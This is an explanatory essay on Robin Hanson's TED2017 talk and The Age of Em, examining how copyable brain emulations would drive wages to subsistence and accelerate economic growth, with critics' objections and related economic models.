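# Robin Hanson's TED2017 talk on uploading brains, and the economy of The Age of Em

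## What Hanson told the TED audience

The economist Robin Hanson gave his twelve-minute talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, at TED's annual conference in Vancouver in April 2017. He supposes that engineers can copy individual human brains into computers, and he works out what economy would follow once the copies could think, earn wages and copy themselves. The talk condenses his book *The Age of Em*, which his George Mason University biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, dates to June 2016. A revised paperback followed in 2018.

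At the time of the talk, Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had master's degrees in physics and philosophy and, according to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, had worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA.

*Mind and meaning* (2017), TED's recap of the day, places Hanson's talk in the fifth session, on 26 April, between Lisa Genova's on Alzheimer's disease and Anil Seth's on consciousness. In *What TED Needs*, posted on his blog Overcoming Bias ten days later, Hanson described the attendees as mainly investors and chief executives looking to meet each other, at a registration price that would reach nearly $10,000 the following year. The online audience was larger and presumably less wealthy. TED lists the recording under August 2017 without a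 view count. An undated copy of TED's page for the talk shows 1,430,160 views, and an undated copy of the YouTube page for the video, posted that September, shows 152,036. Both counts are best read as minimums.

### Ems, and what the forecast takes for granted

Hanson began with three ways machines might become as smart as people. Programmers could keep accumulating better software, as they had for 70 years, but he thought this might take centuries at past rates of progress. Somebody might discover a grand new theory of intelligence and get there much sooner, but Hanson was sceptical. His talk was about the third way, porting the software of the human brain. Porting a program means moving it to a different kind of machine, and programmers can often do this with little idea of how the program works.

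What comes out is an *em*, short for emulation: a computer model of one particular human brain that responds to inputs as that brain would. Talk to it and it might talk back; ask it to do a job and it might do it. People had discussed the idea for decades under the name of uploads, the word Hanson himself used in an essay of 1994. Building an em takes three technologies, and he told the audience that none of them was good enough yet:

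- lots of cheap, fast, parallel computers;
- scans of individual brains, fine enough in space and chemistry to show which cells sit where, what type they are and what they connect to;
- a computer model of each kind of brain cell, covering how it takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

The difference between scans and cell models matters for the economics because each person needs a separate scan, while the same cell models work for everyone. Once the models work, adding a person to the em world takes one more scan and a computer to run it on, and adding a copy of someone already scanned takes only the computer. The website for Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives a rough date for cheap ems, "within perhaps a century".

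Hanson mentioned the questions of whether anyone could build an em, whether it would be conscious or an empty machine, and whether an em of you would be you. He called them fascinating but said he would ignore them and ask what would actually happen, a question he thought was neglected. For an economist's purposes, he can probably ignore consciousness, because an employer pays for what a worker does, and an em by definition does what the original would have done. But everything in the talk depends on someone being able to build an em.

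The forecast also assumes that people mostly leave matters alone. Hanson described his job as telling people what is most likely to happen "if we did the least to avoid it", so a government that capped the copying of ems would have changed the conditions without refuting him. This makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. Hanson was not recommending this future. He had spent four years on the question with what he called standard academic tools, and he offered analysis rather than inspiration. He warned that anyone who was not at least a bit disturbed was not paying attention.

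### Life in a server rack

Ems spend most of their lives in virtual reality. An observer would see only computer hardware in a rack, but the em may experience standing by the sea, with gulls overhead and wind on its cheeks. A human using virtual reality would probably always notice that something was off, but to an em the scene can feel as real as anything else.

Being software also gives an em options that no human has. It can add hardware to run its mind faster, which makes the world around it seem to slow down, or give up hardware and run slower. It can copy itself. The copy remembers everything up to that moment, and if it starts at the same speed, somebody may have to tell it that it is the copy. An em can also leave archive copies of itself, which make it immortal in principle, though Hanson added that this would not usually happen in practice. He did not say why, but presumably a stored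 em stays in storage if nobody will pay to run it. Finally, an em can travel at the speed of light by being sent as data to another computer, which lets it interact more quickly with the ems near its new location.

Hanson used three claims to reason from what ems can do to what they would choose to do. First, ems are human, in that each does what the person it emulates would do in the same situation. Their lives differ from ours mainly because they live in a different world. Second, ems need hardware, energy and cooling, so somebody, usually the em itself, has had to work to pay for every minute it experiences. Third, ems are poor because their population can grow faster than their economy, which drives wages down to subsistence, where pay barely covers the cost of staying in existence.

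Much of Hanson's forecast depends on his claim that ems will be poor. He said that predicting what rich creatures will do requires knowing a lot about what they want, whereas poor creatures mostly do what it takes to survive. Subsistence has been the usual condition of humans in history and of nearly all wild animals, so there is plenty of experience to draw on. Hanson uses this argument to justify describing in such detail a society that nobody has seen. If em wages stayed comfortably above subsistence, ems could indulge their tastes, and he would have to guess what those tastes were.

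Em poverty would look unusual. An em would see a beautiful, luxurious room around it but spend most of its time at a desk there.

Hanson then described the wider world of the ems. Its economy grows roughly a hundred times faster than ours, and a typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed. Ems live in a small number of very dense cities, and humans keep most of the rest of the Earth. Humans "must retire, at once, for good". Because they start out owning all the capital, they grow rich as a group, though people without assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement may starve. The age might last only one or two calendar years, and Hanson declined to guess what would come next.

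### Who gets copied

Ems are human, but the typical em is very unlike the typical human because firms select which ems to copy. A firm that wants many workers of one kind can train a single em for the job and then copy it a million times, a figure from the website for Hanson's book. A copy of a mediocre worker needs as much hardware as a copy of a brilliant one, so firms copy the best workers they can get. Most people whose brains have been scanned find little demand for their copies, and copies descended from a very few people come to make up nearly the whole workforce. Hanson calls all the copies that descend from one human a *clan*.

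Hanson said in the talk that the typical em would be a copy of one of "the few hundred most productive humans", which *Mind and meaning* reported as a couple of hundred. His book gives a figure of about a thousand. The world had some 7.5 billion people in 2017, so 300 originals would be one person in 25 million, and a thousand would be one in 7.5 million. Nobody has measured the number, and little in the argument depends on which figure is right. Either would make ems as select a group as Hanson told the audience they would be, comparable with billionaires, Nobel laureates, Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. He said they would regard ordinary humans with some nostalgia and gratitude but not much respect, as people now regard their ancestors.

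Researchers know a good deal about how productive people differ from others, and Hanson then used those differences to predict what ems would be like. He said they would tend to be smart, conscientious, hard-working, married, religious and middle-aged. This step is weaker than the previous one because a trait associated with somewhat higher productivity across millions of ordinary workers may not distinguish the top few hundred, and being married may accompany success at work without contributing to it.

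Selection narrows the range of people, but Hanson expected enormous variety among ems, much of it new. One of the most important differences is mind speed, which he thought could plausibly range from a million times faster than a human's to a billion times slower. At the slowest speed, one second of experience would take almost 32 years. Fast ems would embody more wealth, win arguments and occupy the best locations. Slow ems would mostly be retirees. He likened them to the ghosts of literature, who are all around. You can interact with them if you pay the price, but they know little, influence little and are obsessed with the past.

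### The plumber, the party drug and the safe

Unlike a human life, an em's life can branch. Hanson said that an em would ordinarily split off a few copies every day, each of which would do a short task and then end. In the book he calls such a copy a *spur*. Spurs are efficient because they do not need to rest for the next day. Some ems would copy themselves whenever demand for them rose. An em designer could outline a large system and then split into copies who fill in its parts, each splitting again as the parts divide into smaller ones, so that in effect one mind designs the whole. Hanson expected this to produce larger and more coherent designs.

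Hanson's most striking example is a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. Each day there were a thousand copies of the plumber. Each copy did one two-hour job, and only one of them continued to the next day. Together they did 2,000 hours of plumbing a day. If the surviving copy was awake for sixteen hours, it had 14 hours of leisure after its job, so the copies spent 99.3 per cent of their combined 2,014 waking hours at work. This agrees with Hanson's statement that they work "well over 99 percent of the time", provided sleep is excluded. Including eight hours of sleep for the survivor lowers the share to just below 99 per cent. Over 20 years, the survivor accumulated memories of about 14,600 hours of plumbing, while all the copies together worked 14.6 million hours.

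The calculation also shows how ems can live a life of leisure on subsistence pay. Running one em through 14 idle hours adds only 0.7 per cent to the computer time the work takes, because a thousand jobs share the cost.

Hanson used an analogy to explain how the 999 copies who stop might go along with it. Imagine that at the start of a party you take a drug that will keep you from ever remembering the party after that day. (He had heard that some people do this.) Towards the end of the evening, you could tell yourself that you are about to die, since the person who wakes up tomorrow will know nothing of tonight, or that you will go on tomorrow and just won't remember what you did. Similarly, a spur near the end of its task can see itself as a new creature with a horribly short life, or as part of a larger creature who won't remember this part. Hanson predicted that ems would take the latter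 view, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along".

Hanson had promised to ignore the question of identity, but it returns here as a question about how ems would behave. His prediction is at least consistent with the rest of his argument, since ems who dread ending would make reluctant spurs, and employers would copy somebody else. The analogy is weaker. The partygoer has one body, which goes home and wakes up. The spur's original may have spent the same hours doing something else, and nothing that was running in the spur is running afterwards. Both cases involve lost memory, but in the em's case a second mind also stops, so someone could be comfortable with the drug and still balk at being the copy.

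Hanson's last example applies copying to politics. A president announces that the country must invade Iraq but says the reason is a state secret. Today you can only decide whether to trust the president. If you were both ems, a copy of the president could explain all the secret reasons to a copy of you inside a safe. Only one bit of information would then come out, a yes or no from your copy on whether it was convinced. One bit is too little to reveal the secret, and you have reason to trust the answer because your copy was you until a few minutes ago, with your values and suspicions.

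Hanson concluded that you would now know there was a good reason. Strictly, you would know only that the reasons would have convinced you. The president's copy could lie, and your copy could not check its claims unless the evidence was in the safe too. Still, this is more than any citizen can learn about a state secret now, and it requires only the ability to make the copies and keep the safe shut.

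### A strange world and its critics

Hanson closed by asking the audience to hold off judging the world he had described. He said they were eager to decide whether they loved or hated it, but their ancestors of thousands of years ago would have loved or hated the present based on the first few things they heard about it, because the present is weird. He advised learning a lot about a strange future before judging it, perhaps by reading a whole book, and then, "if you don't like it, work to change it". This advice is consistent with his forecast, which describes what happens if people do little to prevent it.

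Hanson gave his own verdict on TED in the May post on Overcoming Bias, which an Indian magazine reprinted as *The Problem With TED And What It Needs To Do About It*. He mostly admired TED, whose ritual, music and shared ideals made it about as close as he could realistically expect to come to his ideal religion. But he wrote that speaker after speaker had pointed out some way the world falls short, and none had said which standard kind of market failure was to blame or what drawbacks the usual remedies, regulation and redistribution, might have. The talk that discouraged him most was by Jim Yong Kim, president of the World Bank, who drew cheers when he described fighting the bank's insistence on cost-effectiveness in choosing medical investments.

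Hanson's own talk fits that standard poorly. He described a very large problem, a population of workers who earn just enough to go on existing, but named no market failure behind it. His account does not require one, because em wages fall through ordinary competition among workers whom anyone can copy.

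## Economic theory: why copying would push wages down

Twenty-three years before the talk, Hanson (1994) had already argued in *If Uploads Come First* that competition would push em wages down to subsistence, using the example of a contract lawyer.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who does not mind whether the world contains more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether a contract lawyer's wage, plus interest on any money the copy starts with, covers some minimum standard of living.

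If lawyers earn well above her minimum, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware, and the copy can repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. Her savings therefore do not limit the number of copies. She may like the company of copies and dislike the competition, but these feelings only change her minimum. There is still some expected income at which she will agree to be copied, and she can keep agreeing until wages fall to it.

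Even if most uploads refused such offers, the ones who accepted could supply the whole trade, since doubling one lawyer thirty times produces about a billion. Hanson concluded that a few uploads willing to be copied, as long as there were too many of them to collude, would quickly push the wage down to about the lowest that any of them would accept. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers had risen, and a large share of those still working would be copies of one person. The same would happen more slowly in trades where no upload has experience, because lenders could finance training as well as hardware.

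So far, this argument only brings wages down to the lowest pay the most willing lawyer would accept, which could be enough to live quite comfortably. Hanson admitted that few people who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence pay today. But copying favours the few who would, and investors would speed this up by looking for capable borrowers who value life even when it is hard. He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly would lose money. Those who spent on frills would fall behind, so the comforts uploads kept would mostly be ones that raised their productivity enough to cover the cost.

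Thomas Malthus made the same argument about people in 1798. It has failed in rich countries because their economies have grown faster than people can have and raise children. A copied lawyer can start work at once, and the em population can grow as fast as factories can make hardware. Even Bryan Caplan, an economist who rejects much of the book, accepts this step. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, he calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but thinks it "finally comes into its own" with copied minds. In a passage Caplan quotes from the book, Hanson adds that most pay premiums for talent would disappear, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a dull one. Employers who now economise on lawyers would hire more of them relative to janitors.

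### A growth model with machine workers

The lawyer's story follows one trade and leaves the rest of the economy alone. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper from 2001, modelled the whole economy. The simplest version has one production equation:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

- Y is output per year, and A is the general level of technology.
- L is labour. It equals H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace a human, which includes ems.
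- M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them.
- K is all other capital, such as factories and roads, and also education and training.
- α, β and γ give the strength of each input: 1 per cent more labour raises output by about α per cent.

The three exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. An input's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it, is αY/L for labour, βY/K for other capital and γY/M for computers. (The paper has αY/M for computers, evidently a slip.) Competition sets the wage equal to labour's marginal product. While computers are too expensive to replace anyone, U is zero and the wage is αY/H. The wage then rises with output per person, as wages have done in the industrial era.

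The change comes from investors, who can use hardware either as an ordinary computer or as a machine worker. Owning a computer for a year means giving up the interest on its price and losing money as new computers get cheaper. If a computer costs P, the interest rate is I and prices fall at rate p, owning it costs (I + p)P a year, and nobody will buy one that earns less. Investors will build more hardware for whichever use earns more until both earn the same. So once U is above zero, the wage must also equal (I + p)P, and at a steady interest rate it falls as fast as computer prices do.

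Suppose the hardware for one worker costs $10,000, investors demand a return of 50 per cent a year, and hardware prices halve every two years, which makes p, the annual rate of price decline, about 35 per cent. The wage is then about $8,500 a year. Two years later the hardware costs $5,000 and the wage is about $4,250, both for the em and for any human who does the same work. The em can live on this because it equals the rent on its hardware. The human has to buy food and housing, whose prices have not halved.

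Hanson then put numbers on growth. In steady growth, with a and h for the growth rates of technology and human population, the model gives

growth of Y = (a + α̃h + γ̃p) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Before machine workers arrive, α̃ and γ̃ equal α and γ. Afterwards computers supply labour too, so α̃ drops to zero and γ̃ rises to α + γ. Hanson set α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with human population growing 1.5 per cent a year, technology improving 1 per cent a year and computer prices halving every two years. Before the change, the formula gives growth of 0.0207/0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year, and output doubles every 16 years. After it, growth is 0.1036/0.23, or 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. Most of the jump comes from the rise in γ̃, the weight on falling computer prices, from 0.02 to 0.27. Wages then halve every two years, while the machine workforce doubles roughly every ten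 months.

If customers insist on humans for some services, α̃ might fall only to 0.05. Output then doubles every 27 months. This barely changes the growth result, but it reverses the result for human wages, which eventually rise with world output again because machines cannot compete for that work.

Hanson called these parameter values conservative, and the doubling times are sensitive to them. Raising the three exponents by a fifth, while slowing general technological progress to keep today's growth rate the same, brings the doubling time below six months. If technology also improves with production experience, lowering α̃ from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. The 18-month figure is therefore not a very reliable forecast, though the direction of the change is much more robust.

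The simple model also assumes that machines become able to do all jobs at the same time. In Hanson's second version, machines take over jobs in order, starting with those where the human advantage is smallest. In his example, the human advantage is three times larger in the job at the 75th percentile than in the one at the 25th, and output per human grows 22 per cent a year. Machines then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in about four years. The model's equations imply that human wages fall by about a quarter over this period, even though output per human more than doubles.

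### How poor a poor em would be

The book is less exact about wages than the model. On the book's website, Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of an em's running costs once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful mental tweaks are available. Neither figure of 1,000 comes from data. In a comment on his post *Age of Em Criticism*, he explained that what matters is how many different kinds of worker employers need, and that a thousand people times a thousand ways to train and tweak them, or a million varieties, should be plenty.

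An em that earned four times its running costs could pay for four days of existence with one day's work, which is well above subsistence. Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the book, asked whether wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. Hanson replied that he should have been clearer and guessed that 10 per cent was typical. In *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, on Overcoming Bias, he explained that productivity at the 90th percentile is now about twice that at the 10th in the United States, and five times in developing countries. He guessed that the ratio among ems would shrink to 1.1 or 1.2, which might leave the typical em about two hours a day to spend as it liked. He admitted that he had left the figure out of the book because he had no strong basis for it.

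Even ems this poor need not be hungry or in pain. Humans on subsistence wages go without food, medicine or shelter because they have to buy them, whereas an em's wage buys running time, and a pleasant virtual room costs little more to run than a squalid one. A poor em is instead short of time. It cannot afford many idle hours or a faster mind, and it may have to stop running if its earnings fail. McCluskey thought one could equally describe ems as rich people with high living costs.

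Somebody could still inflict pain on an em deliberately, for instance by enslaving it. Hanson argues that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery, since an owner gains only the difference between what the em produces and what it costs to run. This is convincing if wages are 10 per cent above running costs, but if they are four times running costs, a slave would be very profitable.

### Living on capital

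Humans who competed with ems for work would earn the same wages as ems, which would be too low for humans to live on. Hanson claims that humans would still grow rich, but this depends on their owning capital. In his growth model, the income of people who keep a constant share of the world's capital grows with output at 45 per cent a year, reaching more than 800 times its starting level in 15 years. Wages fall to less than 1 per cent of their starting level over the same period.

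What happens to a person therefore depends mostly on what they own at the start, as Hanson worked out in 1994. Someone with varied assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and keep getting richer. The losers would be people who rely mainly on their ability to earn a wage, including most of the young and nearly all of the poor, and people who have put everything into one asset that does badly. Hanson suggested that people sell fractions of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds. This would work only before the transition, and only if the law allowed such contracts and enough people signed them. He warned that people might choose not to sign, and might later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

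If politicians had to act, Hanson wanted them to tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers rather than ban copying. He noted that, counted per head, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. In the essay, he also warned against especially heavy taxes on uploads because they might provoke a revolt. A modest tax should be consistent with both pieces of advice, since even a small share of an economy that doubles every 18 months soon becomes a large sum, but Hanson did not say how much compensation the losers would need.

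Humans would benefit from this wealth only if the ems did not take it. The 1994 essay compares uploads with short people, who could in principle kill all the tall people tonight but do not, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because nobody knows which group would be next. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live, work, lend and trade within the same institutions as everyone else. The book makes a similar argument about retirees. Workers do not kill retirees and take their savings, because this would threaten the legal and financial systems that workers also rely on, and because they know and like many retirees. Ems retire too, so they would have a further reason to keep the precedent of not killing or robbing retirees.

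Caplan objected, in Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, that ems live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40 per cent. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. At the talk's typical speed of a thousand times human, a year holds 40 generations of 25 years, and the chance is 18 per cent, or about a third over two years. The 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, but the objection holds for any steady risk, so arrangements that look very stable to ems may not last long in human time. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic but answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees.

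### What might hold wages up

Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer who reviewed the book, suggested that ems might come to see copying oneself as taboo, much as people now see teenage pregnancy. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that wages would still fall if ems broke the taboo as often as teenagers do. He later added that taboos about having children had not kept labour productivity high before the industrial era. The first reply seems decisive against a taboo that only ems hold, since one capable em who breaks it can fill a trade with copies. A taboo among lenders and hardware owners would be harder to get round, because copies cannot compete for work without hardware to run on.

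The economist Peter St Onge doubted that the value of labour could fall so far. He expected wages of ten billion times subsistence, because an em's world would cost so little to build and maintain. Hanson answered that St Onge just could not imagine very low marginal productivity. That answer is a bit hasty, because in Hanson's own production function, with the other inputs held fixed, cutting the wage ten-billion-fold takes about 20 trillion times as much labour. Such a gap never arises in the model, because investors start building machine workers as soon as the hardware is cheap enough to compete with a human wage, and the hardware appears instantly.

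But this is the case where computers are the last of the three em technologies to be ready. If the cell models came last, hardware might already be extremely cheap when the first em started work, and early ems could earn far more than their running costs until factories made enough hardware to meet demand. So St Onge could be right about the first ems' wages but wrong about where wages settle. For wages to stay high, something has to stop people from adding ems when each one earns more than it costs.

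Governments could try to keep wages up by regulating copying. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could achieve this, but says it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Without it, some country would allow copying, or people would copy in secret. The higher the rules kept wages, the more an illegal copy would earn, so the incentive to cheat would grow. But a workforce of copies large enough to lower wages worldwide would need a lot of power and cooling, which are harder to hide than software. Hanson's forecast assumes that governments make little effort to limit copying, and he is probably right that a global limit is unlikely in that case, but he has not shown that a determined group of governments would fail.

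### Wages when machines can do all the work

Economists who now study full automation mostly have artificial intelligence in mind rather than ems, but the wage question is much the same. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. He finds that a worker's wage settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replicate the work. This is very close to Hanson's result that the wage equals the rental cost of the hardware. Restrepo also finds that labour's share of income goes to zero, whereas in Hanson's book it rises. They differ mostly because Hanson counts ems as workers, while Restrepo counts what machines earn as income from computing power.

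They disagree about whether human wages would be low. Restrepo proves that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total human wages never fall below what they were before AI, though individual workers can still lose. If some workers withdrew into a zone without AI and produced exactly as before, total output in a competitive economy could not rise, so they must have been producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy and the machine economy can outbid it for them, but Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AI would also expand the supply of both.

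*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a 2023 survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, revised in September 2025, compares humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as natives, wages return to their old level once capital has grown to match the larger population. Copied lawyers would likewise have the same skills as human lawyers, so copying alone would not keep human wages down. The contract lawyer's story suggests otherwise because it holds everything outside the trade fixed.

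Two further assumptions bring wages down in Hanson's model. One is that hardware keeps getting cheaper. In a model inspired partly by Hanson's, Trammell and Korinek find that wages fall if machine workers get cheaper fast enough compared with general technical progress. Hanson puts the first rate at 35 per cent a year and the second at 1 per cent. At those rates, wages fall if ordinary equipment's share of output is above about 3 per cent, and its actual share is well above that. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the value of a unit of computing power levels off above zero, and wages level off with it.

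The other assumption is diminishing returns, which Trammell and Korinek represent as a fixed supply of land or other natural resources. If machines substitute perfectly for people and resources are scarce, wages go to zero. If the substitution is even slightly imperfect, wages may rise, because people become scarce relative to the machines they work with. Natural resources now earn less than 5 per cent of income. By Trammell and Korinek's formula, if that share is 5 per cent and all technical progress goes into the machines, wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 20. This elasticity measures how readily employers swap one for the other. Estimates for capital and labour today are no higher than one.

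An elasticity above 20 seems high for most machines but is more plausible for ems, since an em by definition does what its original would do. The exceptions are jobs in which the customer wants a biological human. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages collapse once machines can do every task, but can keep growing if society reserves enough work for humans, such as the jobs of priests and judges. Hanson's 27-month case has the same implication.

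Economists' recent work supports Hanson's claims about em wages more strongly than his claims about human wages. Free copying and competition are enough to keep an em's pay close to its running costs. His claim that humans must all retire at once also requires that hardware keep getting cheaper or resources stay scarce, and that customers seldom care whether a human does the work.

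## Historical trends and engineering estimates: growth, speed and cities

In Hanson's growth model, output doubles every 18 months once machines can do human work. The hundredfold speed-up in his TED talk would cut today's doubling time from about 15 years to about eight weeks, and in the book he puts it at a month or so. He took these figures mainly from past growth and supports them with an estimate of how quickly factories can reproduce themselves.

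### Growth since two million BC

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes human history as a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. Hanson used 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to 2000, most of which the economic historian Brad De Long had worked out from population figures. Estimating output from population is reasonable for most of history because nearly everybody lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people meant about twice as much output. For the oldest dates, Hanson substituted newer estimates of about 10,000 people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

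He fitted two kinds of curve to these data. One simply adds four exponentials together. The other combines three, using the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the output of the older mode, y is the output of the newer one, and a sets how sharply the economy moves between them. When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher value makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit has a at 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and at 0.094 for industry, which mostly complemented farming.

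| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four curves | Doubling time, combination of three |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the book and on Overcoming Bias, Hanson rounds these doubling times to a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand for farmers and 15 for industry.

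In the three-curve version, farming grew about 240 times faster than foraging, and industry about 150 times faster than farming. Hanson adds an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years. Foraging grew about 150 times faster than brains did. If the next mode speeds up growth by one of these three factors, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

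These numbers agree so closely partly because of the choice of curve. The same exercise with the four-curve sum gives about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent, so the data provide little basis for choosing between a fortnight and four years.

Hanson preferred the three-curve version, but it has the worse record as a forecast. When he fitted both versions to data up to 1900, the three-curve version predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next century, and the four-curve sum predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The three-curve version's parameters also imply that output should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, with the doubling time eventually falling to 6.3 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman,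 2020) reports that output took the whole 19 years to double.

The timing estimate is even less precise. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as farming or foraging, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. A reader complained on Overcoming Bias that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since a jump in 2130 would prove Hanson right, but most people would have forgotten him by then.

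Hanson revised the doubling time more than once. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list in June 1998, Hanson (1998) put it between one month and four years. In the May 2000 version of the paper, he put it in weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote of days, though he said the evidence suggested this only weakly. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he multiplied today's growth rate by 60 to 250 and got a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, while starting from the 6.3-year figure gives roughly a week to a month. The book's figure of a month falls within both ranges.

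### How far two transitions can take a forecast

Three growth modes give only two transitions, which is very little to extrapolate from. Brain growth adds a third transition, but Hanson concedes that it is not directly comparable with economic output. The forager doubling time is not much better than a guess. It rests on two population estimates from before 10,000 BC and on genetic work that "cannot reject exponential growth", which is much weaker than finding exponential growth.

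Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whose essay on long-run growth set off an online debate, doubts that the earlier eras had well-defined growth rates. If growth did not accelerate smoothly, he thinks the most likely alternative is that it was irregular within each era, with some rough ceiling on its speed. Holden Karnofsky discusses the debate in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes. He sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, but he accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

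Roodman's model also fits this history, but without any modes. It uses a single equation in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, roughly in proportion to output raised to the power 0.55. Projected forward, the model has output reaching infinity in a median year of 2047. Roodman does not take the infinity literally, since it would violate the laws of physics, but he thinks it shows that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He also points out that Hanson's curves imply, oddly, that the growth processes behind farming and industry were already under way among our ape-like ancestors, but were too small to notice.

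Roodman later commented that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to informal argument. That seems right. History gives good reason not to assume that the present growth rate is fixed, but hardly any reason to expect a doubling time of a month rather than a year.

### Factories that build workers

Hanson's second route to a monthly doubling relies on factory production rates rather than ancient population figures. In Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he says that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. Human workers take far longer to produce, and more machines are of little use without more people to work with them, so today's economy has to grow mainly through innovation. If factories could make the workers too, this limit would disappear. Economists call this an AK model, after the equation Y = AK, in which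 output Y is proportional to capital K. Because K would include the workers, adding more of everything would not lead to diminishing returns.

This is a better argument than the historical one because it has a mechanism. But the time a factory takes to duplicate its own mass differs from the time an economy takes to double. To double in a month, the em economy has to produce a second copy of everything it has, including power stations and chip plants, which now take years to build.

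*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) tentatively estimates that robots could double in number in about a year, assuming current physical technology and plenty of cognitive work from AI. Growth would speed up as robots became easier to make. Bryan Caplan predicted on Econlib that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month, because of political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He did not say how long any of these would last, and "never" is a strong claim about an economy that can manufacture its workers. But he is right to demand extraordinary evidence for monthly doubling, and Hanson has not provided it.

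Work on explosive growth from AI often starts from ideas instead of factories. Coefficient Giving's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they got richer. AI systems that could replace human researchers might restore it, and so might ems, since a richer em economy makes more ems.

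Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the quantity of inputs, rises by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. Hanson expects most em growth to come from making more ems. If it came from innovation instead, this finding would be a serious problem for him.

The choice of doubling time makes an enormous difference to the forecast:

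| Doubling time | Origin of the figure | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Hanson's growth-mode paper | about 5 quadrillion-fold |
| 1 month | Hanson's book | about 17 million-fold |
| 8 weeks | Hanson's talk | about 10,000-fold |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar | 4-fold |
| 18 months | Hanson's growth model | 2.5-fold |

The difference between the talk and the book matters for energy use. Suppose the em economy starts out using 20 gigawatts, about a thousandth of the world's present energy use, and its energy use grows in step with output. Then 10,000-fold growth would take it to 200 terawatts, ten times what the world uses now, and 17 million-fold growth would take it to nearly twice all the sunlight the Earth intercepts. Ems could avoid this only by becoming vastly more efficient, and they would have to do so while leaving most of the planet to humans.

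The length of the em era also depends on the doubling time. Hanson notes in the *Spectrum* article that the economy doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry. If it doubles about ten times in the em era, monthly doublings would make the era last about ten months, which is roughly how he gets his estimate of a year or two. Yearly doublings would make it last about a decade.

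### Fast minds and small bodies

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, because brains are very parallel. Billions of cells work at once, so a computer can divide them among many processors. If one processor updates a thousand cells in turn, adding a second lets each processor take 500 cells and update them twice as often. Doubling the hardware therefore doubles the speed, so a minute of experience costs an em about the same whether it runs fast or slow.

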